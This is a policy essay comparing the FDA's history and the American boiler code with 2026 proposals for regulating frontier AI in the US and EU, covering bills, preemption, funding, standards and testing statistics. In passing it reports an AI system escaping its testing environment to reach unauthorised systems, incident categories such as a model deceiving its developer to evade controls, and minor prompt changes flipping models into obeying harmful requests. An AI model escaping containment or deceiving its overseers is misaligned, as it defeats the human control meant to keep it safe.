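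An AI regulator that began in 2026 and followed the same timetable would get its last main power in 2082, long after the medium-term range ends. It could move faster, because later legislators can copy a finished design. But any regulator that starts late will have to deal with products already in use, and this will be harder for AI than it was for drugs because nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied.

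### Whether it takes a disaster

The FDA's history only partly supports the common belief that regulators gain power mainly after disasters. The 1938 law followed a series of deaths, but it had existed in draft since 1933, so the deaths influenced when it passed more than what it contained. In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring proof that drugs were effective, because the bill before it already contained that requirement. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and the existing safety rule had kept it off the American market. The FDA has also gained power in quiet years, as in 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees, largely because both patients and manufacturers wanted faster decisions.

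The FDA's history suggests that a disaster can settle in months a debate that has gone on for years, though one agency can't establish a general rule, especially since disasters that led to no law are easy to forget. Advocates therefore need a complete bill ready before a disaster, including the provisions on budgets and hiring, because legislators in a hurry will pass whatever bill is available.

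American politics in 2026 has only partly followed this pattern. In the summer, AI developers disclosed a series of security incidents. When two members of Congress introduced a bill on frontier AI in July, a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited an advanced system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never meant to access. But the lawmakers had released a discussion draft seven weeks earlier, so the incident gave them an argument for a bill they had already drafted. The incident was also not a disaster on the scale of 1937. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the incidents so far have caused neither widespread deaths nor a billion dollars in damage.

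The midterm elections in November added political pressure. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined the two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may not want tests of dangerous capabilities. The new Senate majority is also four votes short of the 60 it needs to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto its bills until January 2029.

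Progress before the election was slow even with support from both parties. Eleven bills from the same package cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. The situation looks more like 1933 than 1938, because the incidents and the election have so far produced many proposals but no new federal powers.

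### Four proposals in Washington

The bill with the most support from both parties is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The congressional history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and the announcement by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) date its introduction to 23 July 2026. Crowell & Moring give June, probably because the pair released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a reworked version, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors.

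Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Representative Pramila Jayapal released her National AI Charter Act on 1 October, as a framework rather than a bill. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress.

| Proposal | Agency | Threshold | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for companies above set levels of revenue and spending | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model for 45 days, then 90, if a catastrophe is imminent |
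| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Advanced development stops until the department has staff and rules, and superintelligence stays banned |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new National AI Charter Authority for the rest | Every "AI company", a term still undefined | High-risk systems need approval before release, and inspectors can order a shutdown |
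| Anthropic's draft | The Department of Commerce | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Commerce can ask a federal judge to halt a model that threatens imminent catastrophe |

The details of Sanders and Casar's bill come from The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and from the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The details of the charter plan come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Baker Botts takes Anthropic's threshold from a framework the company published in June.

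### Deciding whom the statute covers

Most of these proposals define their scope partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and an official can check it against records of chips and electricity. But compute is only a proxy for danger. If better methods let developers build an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would not cover it.

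The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles updates to its threshold badly. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower it, but the bill allows only increases. Sanders and Casar's bill would have its secretary adjust the threshold every year.

Tests of company size raise a different problem because they can miss companies that build powerful models. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heavier duties for "large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, and "very large" ones, for which the same thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends the tiers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced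 AI* (2026) as a way to spare start-ups. But a company has to meet both thresholds to count, so a start-up that has raised several billion dollars to build a single powerful model, and has sold nothing yet, would owe only a public report on release and reports of serious incidents. Anthropic's draft is better designed on this point because it uses "or" where the FRONTIER Act uses "and", and so would cover that start-up.

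### A new agency or an existing department

An existing department can start sooner than a new agency because it already has lawyers, a payroll and a budget. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would give the role to the Department of Commerce. A bill by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns, and Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would put an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. In September the G20 governments endorsed principles that advise against new AI-specific regulators, according to Forkast.

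Commerce has a conflict of interest because it also exists to promote American business. A secretary whose main job is to help companies sell will find it hard to order one of the largest to stop. The department's handling of chip exports has already raised doubts. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, its agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers got in touch, after which the case moved to the Justice Department. A spokesman for Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

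A new agency has a clear purpose and a head with no other responsibilities, but it has little else in its first years. Sanders and Casar would deal with this delay by pausing advanced development until their department is fully staffed and has issued safety rules. Developers normally gain from a slow regulator, but the pause would make them want it to hire quickly. The danger is that Congress could make the pause indefinite, without voting for that, by refusing to fund the department. Companies would probably fight the whole arrangement on that ground.

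The FDA took a middle course. It began in 1906 as part of a chemistry bureau in the Department of Agriculture, became a separate organisation within the department in 1927, and left the department in 1940. A programme lasting decades could reasonably follow the same order, provided that the statute gives the unit its own budget from the start. Setting a date to review the unit's independence would avoid another 34-year wait.

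### Getting information

Powers to require information from developers usually meet the least resistance. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing.

The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, and to tell the Under Secretary about any "critical safety incident". Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it, and report dangers from models they use only internally. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day.

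How early warnings arrive depends on what counts as an incident. The bill lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four require no harm. The escape from a testing environment in July would probably have counted. An official who reads such reports for several years will learn which kinds of failure come before serious ones, which is another reason to start reporting early.

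### Stopping a release

The American drug law of 1938 let a company sell a new drug if the regulator did nothing, but the 1962 law made the company wait for approval. Jayapal's framework follows the 1962 law. A high-risk system would have to pass safety tests in an isolated government facility, and the company would have to wait until an official approved it. The FRONTIER Act is weaker than even the 1938 law, because the developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model.

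In the earlier example, a model that can guide an attack on a water utility is six weeks from release. If its developer is "very large", it must retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed evaluator with continuing access to its records. If the evaluator concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for another 90 days on a full written finding. To renew the order after that, he needs a new finding. The developer can demand a rapid hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and then appeal to the courts in Washington.

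That is fast enough, and the order can also cover training and internal use, which approval at release would miss. But a smaller developer need not have a licensed evaluator, so nobody may notice the problem. The Secretary must also find a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill also exempts publicly accessible information, which gives the company's likely defence a legal basis. Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold and a similar 72-hour deadline, but Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop the company. That requirement protects a company from a vindictive secretary but delays action in an emergency.

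Approval before release puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about its product. It works well where reviewers have reliable tests. Drug reviewers had controlled trials, and even so, critics after 1962 complained that American patients waited longer than Europeans for useful medicines. There is no equally trusted test for whether an AI model is safe, so a reviewer today would often have to choose between approving on weak evidence and refusing everything. The politics are also against it for now, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard. The administration prefers to invite developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a planned release, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

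A regulator could start with the 1938 design. Developers would file their test results a fixed time before release, perhaps 60 days, and could then release unless the regulator objected. This requires far fewer staff than full approval, because officials can let most filings pass and concentrate on the worrying ones. Legislators could then add an approval requirement for one danger at a time, as tests for it became reliable enough. The regulator would still need emergency orders for training, internal use and dangers discovered later.

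### National rules or state rules

American states can pass AI laws while Congress is still debating. They enacted 131 in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier models. More such laws are likely, because after the midterms Democrats hold 30 governorships and full control of six more states than before. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" but said he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association, replied that conflicting definitions and duties fall hardest on small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

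Attempts to override the states have mostly failed or stalled. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Pressure can still work without a statute. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

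The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, and their protections for minors. Trahan's reworked version would let a state law survive if it protected people better than the federal one. Someone, probably a judge, would have to decide which law is more protective, and companies would still face different rules in different states.

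National rules make sense for frontier models, which are the same in every state, and only a national government can bring in its intelligence services or negotiate with China. But Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence in a statute, while the federal regulator meant to replace the states takes years to build. If preemption took effect first, the country could have less oversight after passing a safety law than before. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the regulator had issued its rules and shown that it could enforce them. The June draft would have done nearly the reverse. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's freeze on state laws and its audit duties would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, and a new office would barely have finished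 hiring by then.

### Money and experts

The June draft would have given the regulator's work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in Commerce that tests models with their developers' consent. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Even that was modest, since the three-year total of $300 million is 3% of the minimum a single developer must have spent on AI over three years to qualify as "very large".

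By July, the FRONTIER Act no longer included funding for its implementing office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, also finds no special hiring powers in the bill and very little power to charge fees. The June draft had allowed salaries above the civil-service scale. The bill does not mention CAISI, and it creates the new Under Secretary in one line of the definitions. Supporters praised the revision for its tighter deadlines and what Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, called "new teeth", but the new office would need staff to use these powers.

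A regulator can be funded by appropriations, which the legislature votes each year, or by fees from the companies it oversees. Appropriations leave it exposed to a hostile Congress and to heavy cuts in quiet years. Fees are steadier and grow with the industry, and they now pay for more than half of the FDA's work on human drugs. But the FDA can charge hundreds of companies, while a frontier AI regulator would have only a handful, and losing any one of them would noticeably reduce its income. Jayapal's authority would rely on charter fees. A levy fixed by statute would reduce the risk of relying on so few companies, because they could not bargain over it and the regulator could not lose it by annoying them. Appropriations would cover the early years, before any fees arrive.

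Money does not guarantee staff, because AI companies pay far more than governments. Britain has done best by setting up an expert body without regulatory power. It put £100 million into a taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier models before and after release and publishes research, but it relies on developers to give it access and cannot block a release. Because it had no regulatory duties, it could start work within months and recruit researchers who would not have joined an inspectorate.

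CAISI began as its American counterpart, also without regulatory power, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. It has since lost senior people, including Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. An expert body of this kind is a good first step towards a regulator, because its staff learn to test models before anyone has to defend a decision in court. But it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests and of the government of the day, and a country that stops there has nobody with the power to act on the dangers its experts identify.

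The European Union gave its experts legal power. The European Commission set up an AI Office inside an existing department in 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. Not all of them work on frontier models. In 2021, Stix expected a European AI agency to take about ten years, but the Commission set up a version of one in three.

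### First rules and first enforcement

The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue rules on developers' safety plans, on the licensing of evaluators, and on which changes to a model count as substantial. American agencies have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them, and the comment period alone usually takes one or two months. That leaves four or five months for the Secretary to find an Under Secretary, and for the new appointee to hire staff, write three sets of rules and answer comments from the lawyers of some of the world's richest companies. Large developers have to publish their plans within a year of enactment, so if the rules are more than six months late, developers will have to write their plans before they know what the plans must contain.

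The hardest rule to write is how much danger is acceptable. Under the bill, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet estimate either the benefits or the risk with any confidence, and a company could justify almost any risk by the hope that its model will cure cancer. A usable first rule would replace this comparison with narrower questions, such as whether the model lets an untrained person do something dangerous that they could not do without it.

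Europe has staggered its AI rules so that duties take effect before the power to enforce them. *AI Act*, the European Commission's guide to the law, lists eight bans on particular uses of AI that took effect in February 2025 and a ninth that takes effect in December 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, a little over five years after it first proposed the law in April 2021. Acting through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Existing models pose a similar but much less serious problem than old drugs did for the FDA, since those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

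For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum penalty is $150 million. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would reach that amount after 150 days for a single violation. The maximum set in law matters less than the first attempt to impose a penalty. The Supreme Court's 1911 ruling left American officials with a weak law on false cures until 1938, and Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000 for mislabelling a product that had killed more than 100 people. A new regulator should therefore bring its first case early and choose one that is easy to prove, such as a missing or late report. A company that has seen a rival fined for a late report is more likely to believe that the regulator would also suspend a model.

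### Signs that a regulator exists only on paper

A regulator can have a statute, a director and a website while changing nothing that developers do. Outsiders can usually tell within two or three years, from signs like these:

- The statute names the office but gives it no budget or hiring powers, as in the FRONTIER Act, or legislators authorise money and then fail to appropriate it.
- The top post stays empty or in the hands of an acting head, and technical staff who leave for industry have no successors after six months.
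- The deadline for the first rules passes and companies carry on under plans they wrote for themselves.
- Developers file reports and nobody writes back. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide mainly by asking for more data, and a regulator whose files contain no awkward questions is probably not reading what it receives.
- Journalists and outside researchers keep finding incidents that the regulator did not know about, or knew about and did not pursue.
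- The thresholds stay where they were while less compute produces more capable models, so that each year the rules cover fewer of the dangerous ones.
- No developer has ever delayed a release, changed a model or paid a fine because of the regulator. Perfect compliance would look the same from outside, so the test is whether the companies can name a decision that they would otherwise have made differently.

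## Writing technical standards

Even a narrow rule can be interpreted in different ways. A rule might ban models that let an untrained person do something dangerous they could not do alone. Two laboratories could test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it is banned, because one gave its volunteers an hour and the other gave them a week. A technical standard sets such details in advance, so that the company, the regulator and a court can check a claim in the same way.

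### From a measurement to a legal rule

Someone first has to choose what to measure. For the model in the earlier example, which could guide an attack on a water utility, this might be the share of untrained volunteers who break into a simulated control system with the model's help, minus the share who do so with only a search engine. If 12 in 100 succeed with the model and 2 in 100 without it, the model adds ten percentage points.

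Researchers then validate the measurement. Laboratories that repeat the test on the same model should get similar results, and a model that experts know to be dangerous should score worse than one they know to be harmless. The simulation must also resemble a real utility closely enough for the results to carry over to one. A committee with a deadline will be tempted to skip validation, which is risky because people trust a precise number even when it measures the wrong thing.

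A committee drafts the text, and its members are usually volunteers whose employers pay for their time. The committee works by consensus, so a few stubborn members can delay the draft for months. In Europe, the national standards bodies then publish the draft for comment and vote on the final version. DIN (2026), the German body, took comments on the first standard for the EU's AI Act from 20 February to 20 April 2026 and charged about €150 for a copy of the draft.

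Companies can ignore a technical standard until a law or a regulator refers to it. The European Commission described its procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard and sends officials to their meetings as non-voting observers. It checks the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

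Revising a standard repeats most of these steps, including the legal one. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2.00*, for example, adopts the 2019 edition of the American boiler code. Until the state amends that rule, a later edition has no force under it. This protects the public if the private committee that writes the code weakens it, but the legal version can also fall behind the technical one.

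### Rules for the company and rules for the product

A performance standard describes a property of the product, such as the pressure a boiler must withstand. A management standard describes how the company must organise its work, including who approves a release, which records staff keep, and what they do after an accident. The best-known management standard is ISO 9001, which companies in almost every industry use for quality control.

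A company can follow excellent procedures and still build a dangerous model. But management standards are useful, particularly where nobody yet knows how to measure the danger, because they make someone responsible for a decision and leave records that investigators can use later. They are also much easier to write, so an industry under pressure to produce a standard will tend to produce this kind.

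Management standards also differ more than their titles suggest. The Commission decided that companies could not use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to meet the AI Act's duty to run a quality management system. This was partly because the standard and the law define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards mostly treat risk as anything that might affect an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to other people. The British standards body BSI (2026) also found in a comparison that ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose which controls to apply and does not cover reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

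### The American boiler code

In 1880, a steam boiler exploded in the United States about every two days. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first printed in March 1881, counts 170 explosions in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a much later history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 and does not explain the difference. The higher figure is more credible because it comes from the records of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company and was published within months. Both figures are probably too low, since *Steam*, an engineering handbook of the period, notes that many explosions went unrecorded.

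Boilers were also becoming more common and more powerful. According to ASME, about 100,000 were in service in 1890, and typical engine pressure had risen to 80 pounds per square inch from 30 in 1850. More than 2,000 had exploded in the preceding decade, so a boiler's chance of exploding in a given year was at least one in 500.

Boiler inspection began as a private business. The insurer Hartford, which opened in 1866, looked for cracks because it had to pay when a boiler burst. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called existing state laws almost worthless and demanded compulsory inspection, paid for by licence fees, and a ban on running a condemned boiler for even one more day. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* recounts that Hartford wrote its own construction standards in 1888 and that the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year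 later. But insurance was voluntary, and an owner with a bad boiler had good reason to avoid inspection.

On 10 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A Hartford manager found no carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". If he was right, more frequent inspection would not have prevented the explosion. Boilers with lap seams, in which one plate overlapped the next, were known to crack where inspectors could not see, so only a rule about how boilers were built could address the danger.

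Massachusetts passed its law on boiler operation and inspection in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The first rules filled three pages. The state left the details to a Board of Boiler Rules, and under the Massachusetts General Laws (2021) the board's rules still take legal force once the fire marshal files them. Engineers can therefore update them without waiting for legislators.

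Other states copied the idea but wrote their own rules. A manufacturer who sold across the country had to satisfy each state separately, and C. E. Gorton, who led a campaign for uniform boiler laws, recalled seeing a boiler with 22 official stamps on it. This gave the industry a reason to want a single code. Edward Meier, ASME's president in 1911, proposed one. He also ran a boiler company, according to Invention and Technology. The code committee's chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists eight committee members, including two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors, but nobody who represented the people working beside the boilers.

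Some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted separate rules. John Parker, a Philadelphia boiler maker, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. His language was extreme, but he had reason to worry, because competitors were helping to write rules he would have to follow. Despite these objections, the committee finished the code's 1914 edition, and ASME published it in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

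The code had no inspectors of its own. In 1919, officials from eight states, six cities and one county formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to get "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". An inspector who passed its examination could work in any member's territory, and a boiler with its stamp could be sold there. Manufacturers paid 25 cents to $3 to register each boiler. By 1924, the board had 338 commissioned inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp. Around 2000, ASME reported that 49 of the 50 states had put parts of the code into law.

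### What happened when California adopted it

In 1913, California's legislature told its Industrial Accident Commission to write safety standards, and left the technical details out of the statute so that the commission could change them. Work started in 1914, and committees in San Francisco and Los Angeles met through 1915 and 1916. Their unpaid members came from boiler makers, large boiler users such as Standard Oil, insurers, city governments and trade unions. Public hearings in the autumn of 1916 led to few changes, and the rules took effect on 1 January 1917. This account comes from Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*.

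The commission adopted ASME's code for new boilers and wrote its own rules for old ones. The rules for old boilers set a minimum "factor of safety", the pressure that would burst a boiler divided by the highest pressure at which its owner may run it. Lap-seam boilers up to ten years old needed a factor of 4.5, and those over twenty years old needed 5.5. An owner could keep one of these older boilers that would burst at 550 pounds per square inch, but could run it at no more than 100. The rule let owners avoid scrapping thousands of boilers at once and gave them a reason to replace the worst. A similar rule could work for AI models already in use when a standard takes effect, for example by limiting which tools an untested model may control.

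Western manufacturers had feared losing their market to larger firms in the East under the code. Cook reports that California's leading maker instead built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the ten years before it, and built them 30% more cheaply. This account covers one company during and just after the First World War, when demand for machinery was high, and it appears to come from the commission that had imposed the rules. It shows that the code did not ruin local industry, but not that the code caused the boom.

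### How much safety the code bought

By the early 1900s, according to Cook, between 300 and 400 boilers exploded violently each year and killed 400 to 500 people. The available counts after 1915 do not form a continuous series, so they cannot be used to trace the decline. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 2,612 incidents in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996, but these included minor failures as well as explosions. The Board standardised its reporting only in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* (2002). Plotting the two sets of figures on one chart would wrongly suggest that boilers had become more dangerous.

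Hartford's inspection records offer a better comparison. From 1866 to 1920, its inspectors made about 3.8 million internal inspections and found some 604,000 dangerous defects. Cook also gives separate figures for 1920, and subtracting them from the totals shows how things had changed:

| Per 1,000 internal inspections | 1866–1919 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous defects | 169 | 59 |
| Boilers condemned or refused insurance | 8.4 | 2.9 |

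Both rates fell by about two-thirds. The code cannot explain much of this, because states began to apply it only in 1916 and 1917, and mainly to new boilers. Most of the boilers Hartford inspected in 1920 must have been built before then. Regular inspection, the replacement of wrought iron by steel, and better seams are more likely causes. The figures are also imperfect, since they cover only insured boilers and inspectors may have changed what they called dangerous.

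The history of American steamboats is another reason to distrust any claim that the boiler code by itself ended boiler explosions. Federal rules seem to have cut steamboat explosions sharply at first, but steamboat travel had been getting safer per mile since the earliest boats, and federal research on boilers may have done more good than the rules did. The boiler code probably spread and preserved an improvement that was already under way, which was still very valuable, particularly because boiler pressures kept rising.

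### Europe's standards for AI

Europe planned to have its AI standards ready before the legal duties that depend on them took effect. CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, formed a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In May 2023, the Commission formally requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring, and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

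In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The law allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail. A year after the review, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance.

One standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, is now complete. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires quality management. The citation came three years and five months after the Commission's first request.

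In its checklist, the European Commission tells reviewers to look for reproducible tests, and for requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that advice badly because it is a quality management standard, but any fault lies in the law, since Article 17 of the EU AI Act itself regulates the company. The more technical standards are still in preparation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas to follow.

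The gap is wider for frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice, which they can use to show compliance but gives them no presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested standards now and the work took as long as it did for quality management, the first one would arrive in 2030.

The EU gave missing standards as one reason for postponing its duties on high-risk AI. Under amendments adopted in 2026, the duties for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. Nobody has shown that a committee member stalled on purpose, but companies now know that a slow committee can delay a legal duty they dislike. Legislators could remove the incentive to stall by having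 a basic specification, written by the regulator, take effect automatically if the committee misses its deadline.

| Stage | American boilers | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting committee formed | 1911 | June 2021 |
| First standard published | 1915 | July 2026 |
| Standard gains legal effect | From 1916, state by state | October 2026, for quality management only |
| Wider adoption | Seven states by 1921 | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

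Both histories suggest that a standard takes five to ten years to get from the first committee meeting to general use, even when the industry mostly cooperates. The boiler committee could also draw on 45 years of inspection records, and no comparable records exist for AI.

### Who writes the standard

The members of JTC 21 are much harder to identify than the people who wrote the boiler code, whose names anyone can look up. Its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what in meetings, and the Commission says even its own officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the work.

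The Commission replied that more than half of the experts represent civil society, public authorities and universities, or are independent. That figure comes from a questionnaire the committee gave its own members, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. The Commission also argued that drafting needs people who know how companies build these systems, which is true, and that publishing minutes would damage the standards bodies' commercial interests, since they earn part of their income by selling documents.

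In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have free access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. It did not decide whether the same applies to minutes, agendas and lists of members. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called these "significant issues" in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

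Industry experts belong on standards committees, but outsiders can discount a company's arguments only if they know which company is making them. Publishing members' affiliations and the changes in each draft would take little effort, and it would let outsiders see who asked to replace a numerical limit with a vague phrase.

### Why AI performance is hard to measure

Suppose a standard requires that an AI system fail less than once in 10,000 uses. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

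(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. A computer can run that many automated tests in a day, but no laboratory can recruit 30,000 volunteers to attack a simulated water utility.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) contrasts AI laws, which give no number for acceptable risk, with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation engineers instead combine parts whose failure rates they know, add backups, and trace every line of critical software to a written requirement. Levy and Perl report that no airliner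 has crashed because of a failure in software certified this way. However, the flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes correctly followed a dangerous specification. Nobody can yet trace the behaviour of a large neural network to written requirements, so AI developers have to rely much more on testing.

The 3/n rule also assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue in AI tests. Suppose a script makes thirty thousand prompts from a hundred templates. If all the prompts from one template tend to pass or fail together, the tester has closer to a hundred independent trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

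The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 99% of a system's real uses are like the tests and 1% are unlike anything the testers tried. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate on the familiar uses is probably below one in 10,000, but the system might fail every time on the rest. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 1%, a hundred times the limit, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. Language models are especially vulnerable to this problem because small differences in input can change their behavior. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes of syntax made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

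Attackers search for the cases in which a safeguard fails. If it fails on one attempt in 10,000, someone who can make 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. A standard for misuse therefore has to measure how much effort skilled people need to break the safeguard, because the average failure rate is a poor guide to its security.

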